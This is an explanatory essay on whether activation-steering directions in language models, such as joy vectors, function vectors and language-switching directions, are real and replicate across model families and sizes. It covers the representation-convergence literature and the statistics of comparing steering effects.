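The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that we can believe in unobservable entities because we can manipulate them. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he described an experiment in which physicists looked for quarks by changing the electric charge on a small niobium ball. A physicist told him they did this by spraying the ball with positrons or electrons, and Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". This argument doesn't require a complete theory of electrons. As Ruyant explains in *Extracting Ontological Commitments From Experimental Practice*, an experimenter needs only some low-level knowledge of what the entity can cause.

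Steering seems to fit this argument in one respect, since a joy vector can work even though nobody has a full theory of how the model works. But manipulation alone is too weak a test, because even a random vector can have a small, repeatable effect, and every direction in the space would then count as real. The physicists also knew what effect to expect from electrons and relied on it to investigate something else. A joy vector would come closer to this standard if researchers could predict its effect on new tasks, at new strengths and in combination with other vectors.

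Hacking's critics have also argued that his standard is too generous in physics. Physicists manipulate quasi-particles, such as the "holes" that carry charge in semiconductors, although a hole is a collective effect of many electrons and not a separate particle. Similarly, a steering vector might reliably produce joyful text by increasing praise, exclamation marks and first-person enthusiasm together, even if the model has no single direction for joy. Hacking's argument therefore gives some support to the claim that the vector has reliable causal effects, but less to the claim that the model uses the direction when nobody intervenes.

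### Do models converge?

Agreement between models is less surprising if we already expect them to be similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data. It suggests three pressures towards convergence: fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few, larger models are better able to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. If this is right, separately trained models should often arrive at similar representations of joy, which makes a real and shared direction more plausible before any steering test.

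In its best-known experiment, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compares language models with vision models. The language models were given captions from Wikipedia, and the vision models were given the matching pictures. The experiment measured how many of each item's nearest neighbours in one model were also its nearest neighbours in the other. The overlap increased as the language models improved, but only reached 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The standard test uses 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so a score of 0.16 means that the two models share about 1.6 neighbours out of ten. That is far more than the 0.1 expected by chance, but most of the neighbours are still not shared.

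*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. Some similarity scores rise when models have longer activation lists, even if the models are unrelated, and searching for the best-matching pair of layers gives higher scores to models with more layers. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions to measure the scores expected by chance, then corrected for them. After the correction, the correlation between alignment and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares all the similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours.

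One research team concluded that models converge on which items are close to which, but not on the overall geometry. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replied that correcting the best score over many layers can itself remove a global trend, so global convergence remains an open question. This matters for steering because shared neighbourhoods don't guarantee matching directions. A joyful text could have the same ten neighbours in two models, even if a single straight line leads from neutral to joyful texts in only one of them.

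A more basic problem is that models can get high similarity scores from shared design, without any learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that, on one common measure, language models with random weights had a similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. This is a strong reason not to treat such scores as evidence of shared knowledge. It is a weaker objection to steering replications, because an untrained model can't write joyful prose whatever vector is added. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that the hypothesis needs a stronger account of what fixes the content of a representation. It suggests studying what representations do in a task, and steering at least tests an effect on behaviour.

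### The same world or the same text

Genuine convergence can have more than one cause. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) points out that models trained on the same data may grow alike because they get better at capturing the quirks of that data. Agreement between models trained on different datasets is better evidence that they have learned something about the world, and agreement between models trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, is better still. For example, Huh and colleagues report roughly the same arrangement of colours whether it is derived from which colours appear together in images or from which colour words appear together in text, and this arrangement resembles human colour perception.

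Steering replications mostly compare language models with other language models, which learn from overlapping web text. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) suggests that this shared training data matters. As the set of items grew, the overlap in neighbours between vision and language models fell by up to a factor of 50, while the overlap between models of the same kind fell by at most a factor of two. Models that learn from similar material seem to agree on fine details, whereas agreement between text and image models may mostly reflect broad categories.

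Models may agree because they learned from the same text, which mainly weakens the claim that a direction is specific to one concept. Suppose joyful web text contains many exclamation marks, and every model has learned a direction that combines joy with exclamation marks. The models could really use this direction, and its effect would be repeatable, but calling it a joy direction would be a mistake. Testing more models trained on the same text would not solve this problem.

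### Some kinds of agreement are stronger than others

"The result replicated" can mean that models agree roughly or very closely. The weakest kind of agreement is an effect with the same sign. A vector with no real effect still has about an even chance of raising the joy score in any one model. Five successes on this test therefore multiply the odds of a real direction against noise by only about 19, compared with 1.9 million for the stricter test in the worked example.

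A similar dose-response, meaning that the effect changes in a similar way as steering gets stronger, is somewhat better evidence, because noise would have to match a whole curve. But a shared general shape is weak evidence, since steering effects often rise to a peak and then fall. A peak at the same strength relative to the activation in every model would be more convincing. Wu and colleagues found the rise and fall across several sizes of Qwen model, but the position of the peak varied.

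Similar relations among concepts are harder to get by accident. A researcher can build vectors for ten emotions in each model and measure the cosine similarity of all 45 pairs. If joy is close to gratitude and far from grief in one model, the same should hold in the others. The models don't need to have the same axes, because rotating a model's axes doesn't change the angles between its vectors. The 45 values are not independent, so the researcher should shuffle the emotion names in one model to see how much agreement to expect by chance. Given what Gröger and colleagues found, comparing which emotions are closest is also safer than comparing exact angles. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise separates agreement on relations from agreement on distances. The main weakness of this evidence is that models trained on the same text would probably learn the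 same relations among emotion words, whether or not they use those directions to write.

Successful transfer is the strongest of these kinds of agreement. The researcher takes a vector from one model, converts it with a fitted map and uses it to steer another model, as Huang and colleagues did in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025). Transfer succeeds if the second model responds to the converted vector in the predicted way. How much this proves depends on the map. Yao and colleagues warn that a flexible enough linear map can make convergence on a small sample almost trivial. If the researcher fits the map to the same joyful and neutral texts that produced the vector, a perfect fit will simply turn the first model's mean difference into the second model's own. Transfer is much more informative when the map is fitted to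 texts unrelated to joy. Even then, a direction for exclamation marks could transfer just as well, so the researcher still has to check what else the vector changes in the second model.

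## What happens when steering results are repeated in other model families?

Some steering directions have worked in every model family where researchers tried them, but others worked well in one model and not at all in another. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal in 13 chat models, and Wu and colleagues got positive effects in all 17 models they tested. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) had much less success in *Steering off Course*, where they tested three well-known methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. Earlier papers had tested these methods on a handful of models.

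### Thirty-six models from 14 families

Two of the methods build on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For example, given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a good model will write "small". Both methods are meant to capture the effect of the examples in a single vector, so that the model can do the task without them.

A function vector comes from the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. The researcher averages each head's output over many prompts that each contain ten examples of the task. The researcher then gives the model prompts whose examples have shuffled answers, replaces one head's output at a time with its average from the earlier prompts, and measures how much this helps the model answer correctly. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that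 help most. The researcher adds it to the residual stream while the model handles a prompt with no examples.

A task vector is simpler to make. The researcher records one layer's activation on a prompt with five examples, then uses it to replace the activation on a prompt with no examples.

Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation between English and four other languages in both directions. They compared each vector's accuracy with the same model's accuracy when its prompt contained five examples. The table gives the share of model-task pairs in which the vector recovered a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

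| Method | Half | 75% | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The default settings already included a search for the best layer. The full search also tried eight values for the number of heads and eight for the strength, or about 2,000 settings for a model with 32 layers. Reporting the best of so many settings makes the method look better than it is, and Da Silva and colleagues describe their own count as optimistic. But chance contributes little when the answer has to be one particular word, so the search probably found real effects that the default settings had missed. The remaining failures are more striking, since for 24% of the pairs no setting recovered even half of the accuracy.

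The best layer, strength and number of heads varied widely between models. In one Mistral model, the vector for capital cities didn't work until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. This is evidence against the theory behind function vectors, that a handful of heads produce most of the effect. Function vectors worked better on average in models with further training, such as instruction tuning, while task vectors worked worse.

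The third method, DoLa, compares the model's final token probabilities with those implied by an earlier layer, without adding a vector. It favours tokens whose probability has risen between the two, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges gradually in the later layers. The original paper tested it only on the first generation of Llama models. In the 7-billion-parameter version, Da Silva and colleagues confirmed that DoLa raised accuracy from 26% to 32% on one measure from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that elicit plausible falsehoods. Of nine other models, one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 44% to 39%. The team also found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers tended to rise sharply at the same layer, so comparing the final layer with earlier ones did little to distinguish them.

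### What carries over to mean-difference vectors

These methods all differ from mean-difference steering. A function vector adds up head outputs without subtracting a contrasting set, a task vector overwrites the activation, and DoLa changes only the final probabilities. The tests are also stricter than most steering tests. A steering vector counts as a success if it makes text somewhat more joyful, but a vector that produces the right Spanish word half as often as five examples do is far below the 90% mark. We therefore can't use the 20% figure to estimate how often a joy vector would fail in a new model.

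The lessons that carry over are that success in a few models was a poor guide to the rest, and that settings suited to one model often hid an effect in another. Da Silva and colleagues also couldn't predict which models would fail. They compared design choices such as the number of layers and heads, vocabulary size and activation functions, but found no clear pattern apart from the unusual behaviour of Gemma 2 9B. They suspected that a second stage of pretraining might matter, but saw no significant difference in the one model family where they could check.

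Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used a method closer to the usual one. He built function vectors by subtracting the average activation on 15 prompts without examples from the average on 15 prompts with them, and tested 12 tasks on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. Some tasks worked in every model, such as forming past tenses, where accuracies ranged from 0.82 to 0.98. Others depended heavily on the model. Naming the category a word belongs to, such as "animal" for "dog", reached 0.90 in the Gemma base model but only 0.09 in the Llama base model.

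Steered accuracy was high mainly where the model could already do the task without examples, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. Part of this relationship comes from the measure itself, because a model that starts with high accuracy will probably end with high accuracy whatever the vector adds. Still, the result suggests first checking whether a model can do the task when asked, because if it can't, a failure to steer it there is weak evidence about directions.

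### Effects that appear at different settings

Switching the output language is one of the clearest successes. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) switched seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Granite families between English and Chinese. He found the main directions along which activations vary and steered with the one that best separated the two languages, rather than with the mean difference. In each of the four mid-sized models, which have 8 to 12 billion parameters, at least one combination of layer and steering strength gave complete control both from English to Chinese and from Chinese to English.

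These were the best results from a large sweep, but they are unlikely to be due to chance. In a small Qwen model, steering toward Chinese produced text that was 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of equal size. The effect was also fairly specific to language. On 200 science questions, moderate steering made the same model reason in Chinese 98% of the time and cut its accuracy from 92% to 80.5%. Most of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and accuracy among the 174 valid answers was 92.5%.

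The best layers differed by model, language pair and direction of the switch. When Srivastav steered Qwen 3.5-9B toward English, 83% of outputs across the whole sweep switched language without becoming repetitive, compared with 7% toward Chinese. A researcher who tried one arbitrary setting would usually have concluded that the model couldn't be steered into Chinese, even though the best settings worked perfectly.

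Explaining by analogy is a subtler behaviour, and the results are less clear. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, built mean-difference vectors from prompts that asked for either an analogy or a technical explanation. He chose the best layer on one set of prompts and tested on 300 others. A large Qwen model rated each response from 1 to 5 on three qualities. His combined score for the three rose in all seven instruction-tuned models, by between 0.15 and 0.81, but the separate ratings are more informative.

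| Model | Change in analogy quality | Change in fluency | Change in following the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.42 | +0.52 | +0.41 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.79 | +0.35 | +0.30 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +0.85 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.24 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.36 | +0.33 | +0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +0.80 | +0.64 | +0.44 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +0.36 | +0.12 | +0.12 |

Xu describes the effect as specific to analogies, but in the smallest Gemma model fluency rose more than analogy quality did. One possible reason is that the judge rated responses with good analogies higher on everything, since asking for an analogy in the prompt also raised fluency ratings in all seven models. The effect was arguably most specific in Llama, where only analogy quality improved, though the combined effect there was the smallest in the table.

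Xu ran the random-vector, reversed-sign and creative-writing controls only on Gemma 2 9B. The positive effect replicated in three model families, but the evidence that it depends on the vector's direction comes from one model. An effect can replicate in another model without being as specific to the vector's direction. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a function vector in a Llama model had an effect of 0.82, while four other directions of equal size had effects ranging from −0.32 to 0.09. Specificity differed in the study's second model, so a control that succeeds in one model still needs to be run in others.

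### Joy in three models

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) used a real joy vector, like the one in the example so far, to steer three models that accept text, sound and images. They computed the vector by subtracting average activations on neutral samples from those on joyful ones, then removing the two main directions of variation from the result. They added it at four layers, each time at 12% of the size of the activation. For the second and third models, they picked layers at similar relative depths to those in the first. A separate classifier estimated the probability that each response was joyful, and these estimates were averaged over 30 neutral prompts.

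The probability rose by 0.549 in Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.415 in Phi-4-Multimodal, but by only 0.022 in MiniCPM-o 4.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the two models where steering worked, the joy vector also raised joy clearly more than it raised any other emotion. The calm vector had a similarly specific effect on calm only in Phi-4, and the vectors for the other emotions did not have specific effects in either model.

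A reviewer could combine these results into one number with a fixed-effect meta-analysis, which assumes that the true effect is the same in every model. It weights each estimate by 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so more precise estimates count more. The standard error is roughly the width of the 95% confidence interval divided by 3.92.

| Model | Effect | 95% interval | Standard error | Share of weight |
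|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | 0.077 | 20% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.415 | 0.289 to 0.536 | 0.063 | 29% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.022 | −0.064 to 0.122 | 0.047 | 51% |

The weighted average is 0.24, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.31, but 0.24 lies outside all three models' individual intervals. Reported alone, the average would look like solid evidence that joy steering has a moderate effect. MiniCPM has the most precise estimate, probably because steering changed so little in that model, and so it gets half the weight.

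The heterogeneity statistic Q measures how poorly the average fits the individual models' effects. For each model, the reviewer squares the difference between its effect and the average, then multiplies by the model's weight. The results are 16.3 for Qwen, 7.7 for Phi-4 and 21.1 for MiniCPM, which add up to a Q of about 45. If the three models shared one true effect, Q would be about 2 on average (the number of models minus one), and a value of 45 or more would occur less than once in a billion times.

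A random-effects meta-analysis allows the true effect to differ between models. It gives an average of 0.32 with an interval from about −0.01 to 0.65, which now includes zero. Three models are too few to estimate well how much the effect varies between them, so this interval is rough. Reporting the three effects separately is much more useful than reporting either average.

The measured size of the effects also depends on the judge. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 score joy steering in Qwen on 150 prompts, the increase was 0.246, less than half the classifier's figure. The two judges ranked the responses similarly by joyfulness, with a correlation of 0.81, so there is little doubt that the effect exists. But comparing the GPT-5.5 score for one model with the classifier's score for another could easily make a change of judge look like a difference between models.

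### What a failed replication can mean

A failure to steer another model toward joy has several possible explanations. The simplest is that the model has no joy direction, which would be strong evidence against a universal one. Alternatively, the model might represent joy in a way that no single direction captures, the researcher might have used the wrong layer or strength, or the vector might be a poor estimate of a direction that does exist.

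A failure is weaker evidence against a real direction when these other problems are more likely. In the earlier worked example, a real direction passed the test 90% of the time, and each failure divided the odds that the direction was real rather than noise by 9.5. If wrong settings and poor vectors were common enough to cut the 90% to 50%, each failure would divide the odds by only 1.9, and each success would multiply them by 10 instead of 18.

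Steering at the wrong layer or strength is a very common problem. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Wang and colleagues could read emotions from the activations most accurately at the last layer. Adding the joy vector there raised the joy score by only 0.021, about the same as a random vector, while adding it at layer 18 raised the score by 0.152 and using four layers gave 0.549. The wrong strength can also hide an effect. Xu's Gemma models responded best at a multiplier of 1 and collapsed at 1.5 or more, but his Qwen models were still improving at 2, the largest value he tried. If he had used the Qwen setting on Gemma, steering would have appeared to fail.

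The clearest evidence about poor vectors comes from *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026), which tested 512 concepts: fears, moods, personas, kinds of expert and favourite places. Half of the prompts used to build each vector began with an instruction, such as to play someone afraid of marriage. Every prompt to Llama 3.1 8B ended with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's reply, and the researchers could record the activation at any of them.

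The choice of token greatly affected the results. With mean-difference vectors, the success rate for fears was 5.9% using the third token and 72.5% using the first. For moods, the third token did better, at 97.1% compared with 53.9% for the first. The scoring was generous, since a response counted as a success if it worked at any of several strengths, but the same rule applied to the vectors that reached only 5.9%, so it can't explain the gap. Anyone who had tried only the third token would have concluded that Llama had no usable directions for fears.

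Davarmanesh and colleagues then automatically chose the token that attended most to the instruction at each layer. This raised the average success rate for mean-difference vectors to 74.4%, from 42.1% with the third token. They also trained a more complex method on graded labels, based on how much each prompt's token attended to the instruction, instead of yes-or-no labels. This change had less consistent results, even between two closely related models. Graded labels raised the success rate from 74.7% to 83.0% in Llama 3.3 70B but lowered it from 83.0% to 72.5% in Llama 3.1 70B. With three times as much data, graded labels did slightly better than yes-or-no labels in the second model as well.

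Braun found that too few examples can also produce a poor vector, especially for behaviours that are hard to steer. If the same is true across models, giving every model the same number of examples would produce the noisiest vectors in the models where steering has the weakest effect. Computing a vector from each half of the examples and comparing the two would reveal this problem with little extra work.

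A non-linear representation is harder to diagnose. If a model arranges a concept around a circle, as several do with the days of the week, adding the same vector can help from some starting points and hurt from others. One possible test is whether a non-linear classifier can read the concept when a linear one can't, but this doesn't settle whether steering will work. In 10 of 72 cases, Nadaf found that steering worked even though applying the model's own output step to its earlier activations didn't reveal the correct answer. A small non-linear classifier recovered the answer in five of those cases. Difficulty reading a concept is therefore weak evidence that no vector can steer it.

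Finally, the test may be unable to show an effect. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studied vectors meant to make a model acknowledge a planted cue in its written reasoning. In Gemma 3 12B, some vectors had no effect in the setting that produced them but worked in another. The evaluation setting affected the results more than the source of the vector did. A failure on one set of prompts may therefore be due more to those prompts than to the model.

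### Is MiniCPM a special case?

Wang and colleagues call MiniCPM a "boundary-condition model" rather than a simple replication failure. They deserve credit for setting their thresholds in advance and reporting that MiniCPM missed them. The label is less convincing, because they seem to have chosen it after the failure, and they support it mostly with other things that went wrong in the same model.

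One of these was a formula for predicting the best layer to steer. It combines how well a classifier can read the emotion at each layer with how many layers follow, and it has two adjustable numbers that Wang and colleagues fitted separately for each model. Even with these fitted, the formula predicted layer 10 for MiniCPM, but the measured best was layer 19, so the formula is incomplete. This error doesn't explain the missing joy effect, because the formula predicts where steering works best, not whether it works at all.

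Measurements of how MiniCPM arranges emotions were also unstable. That could mean the model represents emotions unusually, but we would also expect instability if the vectors were poor estimates.

MiniCPM's measured peak at layer 19 provides little support for Wang and colleagues' claim that all three models respond best to steering at similar relative depths, unless the peak clearly exceeds what random vectors produce. Any scan of 36 layers has a highest point, even if every effect is noise.

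Wang and colleagues say that MiniCPM shares no lineage with Qwen, but its developers' model card, *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026), lists Qwen3-8B as one of the models they built it from. The joy effect was therefore strong in one Qwen-based model, strong in the unrelated Phi-4 and absent in another Qwen-based model. Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 are different generations, and MiniCPM's developers added a lot of their own training, so there is some basis for contrasting them. Still, the results suggest a more specific explanation for the missing effect than an unfamiliar architecture.

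The failure to steer MiniCPM seems at least as likely to come from a wrong strength or a poor vector as from a missing direction. The replication tried only one strength and chose its layers by matching relative depth. MiniCPM's developers also advertise control over the emotion in its speech, so the model probably represents joy somehow. Trying a wider range of strengths and running a split-half check on the vector would test both explanations. Steering plain Qwen3-8B with a vector built from the same joyful and neutral texts would show whether the problem existed before MiniCPM's developers added their own training.

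The boundary-condition explanation could also gain some support by predicting new results. Emotions were easiest to read in MiniCPM at layer 10 of 36, which is unusually early. If this marks a boundary case, researchers could find the most readable layer in ten new models and record which models should resist joy steering before trying to steer them.

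## Does the effect hold, grow or fade with model size?

When steering works in one model family but not another, the cause is hard to find because the families differ in so many ways. Models of different sizes within one family should be easier to compare, because they share a developer, a design and much of their training data. Yet different researchers have reported that steering fades with size, grows with size, stays about the same, or works only in the largest model. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in how strongly they steered and at which layer.

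### What each explanation predicts

If a joy vector follows a direction that models really use, it should increase joy at every size where the model can write joyfully, but not necessarily more strongly in larger models. A larger model might represent joy more distinctly, which would make steering easier. It might also spread joy over several directions or recover from the steering, either of which could weaken the effect. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that models can correct themselves partway through an answer when someone steers them toward something irrelevant. Some models did this more than others, but the results don't show whether size, architecture or training made the difference.

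If the vector does nothing, the measured effects should scatter around zero at every model size. With only a few sizes, they can still look like a trend by chance. Three random numbers will steadily rise or fall one time in three, while five will do so only one time in 60.

We would expect steering to work at every model size whether the vectors captured a real concept direction or a shared artefact. An artefact's effect could also grow or fade with size, because larger models might respond more strongly to a quirk in the wording of the example texts or might ignore it more easily. A rise or fall therefore can't prove or refute a concept direction by itself. It would count as evidence only if just one of the explanations had predicted it.

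A trend with model size can also come from differences in the models' probabilities before steering. Adding 1 to the difference between two answers' logits raises the probability of the favoured answer to 73% if it starts at 50%, but only to 98% if it starts at 95%. If larger models start with probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, the same logit change will shift those probabilities less.

### A decline in three Llama 2 models

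The best-known report of fading is *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, by Ali, Xu and colleagues. They built refusal vectors for the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, then added or subtracted each vector at every layer in turn. For each model they took the largest change in how often it chose the refusing answer to a two-choice question. They summarised the decline with the formula

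y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest.

Ali and colleagues fitted the formula, which has three adjustable numbers, to three models. Such a formula can match almost any three values that fall quickly and then level off, so the good fit doesn't test it. The formula also fails outside the range of the data. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it predicts that steering would change the refusal rate by 166 percentage points, but the largest possible change is 100.

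Within that range, about 92% of the drop described by the formula comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the effect is nearly the same in the two larger models. The evidence that the effect fades with size is therefore mostly a comparison of two models on one behaviour.

Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it enters. That is possible, but their results also fit another explanation. Subtracting the vector had a bigger effect than adding it at all three sizes, and they think this is because safety training had already pushed the chat models close to their maximum rate of refusal. If the larger models start closer to that limit, that could explain part of the decline. Steering strength could matter too, since they scaled each vector to the average difference between its own example texts and don't report trying other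 strengths.

In *Adaptive Activation Steering*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) reported that steering made answers more truthful in LLaMA models with 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. However, they steered individual attention heads, used directions from trained probes and adjusted the strength for each activation, so their results don't show whether the effect of a plain mean-difference vector fades with model size.

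### The same curve at a different strength

A later study that Ali also worked on, *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025), makes the strength explanation more plausible. The researchers steered Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters at strengths from −10 to +10. Averaged over behaviours such as honesty and power-seeking, steering increased the intended answers at strengths up to +2 in the smaller model and +6 in the larger one. The peak was about equally high in both, but the larger model needed stronger steering to reach it.

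On this evidence, the vectors in the 70-billion-parameter model had to be applied about three times as strongly to have an effect, but their maximum effect was just as large. A test at a single low strength would have made the larger model look harder to steer.

To see how far this can mislead, suppose two models respond identically to pushes of the same strength relative to the length of their activations. In both, the effect rises to a peak and then falls as the push gets stronger. Say the larger model's activations have length 30 and the smaller model's have length 10.

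| Length of push | Relative strength, small model | Effect, small model | Relative strength, large model | Effect, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Even if both measured correctly, a researcher who used a steering vector of length 3 would report that steering fades with model size, while one who used a vector of length 9 would report that it emerges with size.

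Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found the same kind of reversal in real models. He compared steering in ordinary chat with steering when the same model worked as an agent with tools. In all five combinations of model and steering goal that he could score, the effect was larger in the agent setting at some strengths and larger in chat at others. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio between the two effects ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. The same arithmetic applies when comparing models of different sizes, although Pinto compared settings, not sizes. His results also show that raw strengths aren't comparable across models. In chat, the vector reached half its full effect at a strength of 4.8 in Llama 3.1 8B and about 2,320 in Gemma 3 12B.

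The stretched curve doesn't explain all of Hao and colleagues' results. If the larger model needed three times the steering strength for every effect, a strength of +2 should also have damaged it less than the smaller model. But on a general knowledge test, vectors built from 89 examples raised the smaller model's score by 3.7% at that strength and lowered the larger model's by 8.4%. On realistic questions unlike those used to build the vectors, steering made no clear difference at either size. The stretch usefully describes one set of curves, but two models are too few to establish a rule about size yet.

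### What counts as an equal push

Some researchers scale a push relative to the activation it changes, but their methods differ. Raj divides the length of the push by the average length of unsteered activations at that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the length of each token's own activation, and Srivastav measures the relative change in the activation after steering.

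Another reasonable unit for steering strength is the length of the mean-difference vector, which measures the natural difference between texts with and without the concept. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) used this unit for a fear vector in a model that reads text and images. The activations had lengths of about 244 to 391, and the vectors 33 to 59. A steering vector as long as the activation would have been about seven times the natural difference, far outside anything the model normally encounters.

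Steering strength can be measured relative to the length of the activation or the length of the steering vector, and the two measures can disagree across model sizes. Wu and colleagues found that the vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length across the Qwen3 models, with no clear pattern by size. A push as long as the activation is therefore more than eight times the vector's length in one model and less than four times in another. Nobody has shown which measure makes pushes more equal across models, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that scaling by activation size doesn't guarantee the same effect on the model's computation.

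Even when a steering vector's length is a fixed fraction of the activation's length, its effect depends on the activation's direction. Adding a vector half as long as the activation turns the activation by 27 degrees and makes it 12% longer if the two are at right angles. If their cosine similarity is 0.5, it turns the activation by 19 degrees and makes it 32% longer. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied the changes in angle and length separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They found that the angle carried nearly all the information about concepts such as truthfulness and sentiment, while the length mostly affected whether strongly steered text stayed fluent. Activation lengths varied much more from text to text in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen, so dividing by an average length works less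 well in Gemma.

Since no single conversion is clearly right, it is much safer to compare whole curves than single strengths.

### Seventeen models from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters

Wu and colleagues ran the largest size comparison so far. In a deliberately simple first test, they added raw mean-difference vectors for concepts such as Paris at a fixed layer, with the same multiplier in every model, and measured how much this raised the probability that the next token was a word for the concept. The effect grew steadily across five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which looks like an ability that emerges with size.

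They then changed the procedure in several ways. They scaled every push to the activation:

h' = h + c·|h|·v/|v|

Here |h| and |v| are the lengths of the activation and the vector, and c is the relative strength. They also changed the measure of success to the difference in log probability between words for the concept, such as Paris, and words for a paired concept, such as Tokyo.

They chose a layer and steering strength separately for each model. For the main series of Qwen3 models, they tried three layers and five strengths, picked the best combination using 18 of their 24 concepts, and scored it on the other 6. They repeated this with different splits until every concept had been used for scoring.

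The effect was now significantly positive in all 17 models.

| Family | Models up to 14B | Models of 24B and above |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.6B: 9.4; 1.7B: 17.2; 4B: 6.9; 8B: 13.2; 14B: 13.1 | 32B: 4.9; 72B: 7.1 |
| Llama | 1B: 11.0; 3B: 13.1; 8B: 11.0 | 70B: 4.5 |
| Phi | 3.8B: 29.4; 14B: 17.8 | |
| Mistral | 8B: 7.0 | 24B: 5.5 |
| Gemma | 9B: 21.0 | 27B: 22.9 |

Most of the largest models have small effects, but their results aren't directly comparable with those of the smaller models, because Wu and colleagues tried only two layers and three strengths in models with 24 billion parameters or more. They ran some large models at lower numerical precision, but this probably doesn't explain the small effects, since lowering the precision of the 32-billion-parameter model made little difference.

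Wu and colleagues looked for a trend with model size only in the five smaller Qwen3 models. The estimated effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in size, but the 95% interval ran from −0.11 to +0.73, so the trend was not significant.

The effect rises and then falls as steering strength increases, as Bas and Novak also found for trait expression. The peak varies between models, so comparing them at any single setting is misleading. At one fixed setting, the share of concepts that passed all the tests was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest. With settings chosen for each model, the shares were 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. Small samples may partly explain the difference, because the first set of figures seems to come from only eight concepts, in which case 0.25 means two passed.

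### How strong is the evidence that size makes no difference?

The interval around the slope looks too narrow. Wu and colleagues calculated it by resampling the concepts, which shows how much the slope might change with other concepts in the same five models. A claim about size also depends on whether each model is typical of its size, and five averages that range from 6.9 to 17.2 in no particular order can't show that. An ordinary regression on the averages in the table gives a similar slope of 0.30, but its 95% interval runs from about −3.7 to +4.3.

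Wu and colleagues' follow-up analysis gives the same slope of +0.31, with an interval from −2.87 to +4.05. They attribute the extra width to using three test prompts per concept instead of six, but halving the number of prompts should widen an interval by about 40% at most, and this one is eight times as wide as the earlier one. The evidence is therefore compatible with steering that gets much stronger with model size, much weaker, or neither. Wu and colleagues correctly report that they found no detectable trend and caution that this isn't evidence that there is none.

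The follow-up analysis also weakens their account of the original rise. They attribute it to a combination of raw units, the original measure of success and a fixed setting, and say that correcting any one of these removes the trend. They tested this with all four combinations of raw or scaled pushes and fixed or chosen settings, and none showed a significant trend. With raw pushes and a fixed setting, the slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62.

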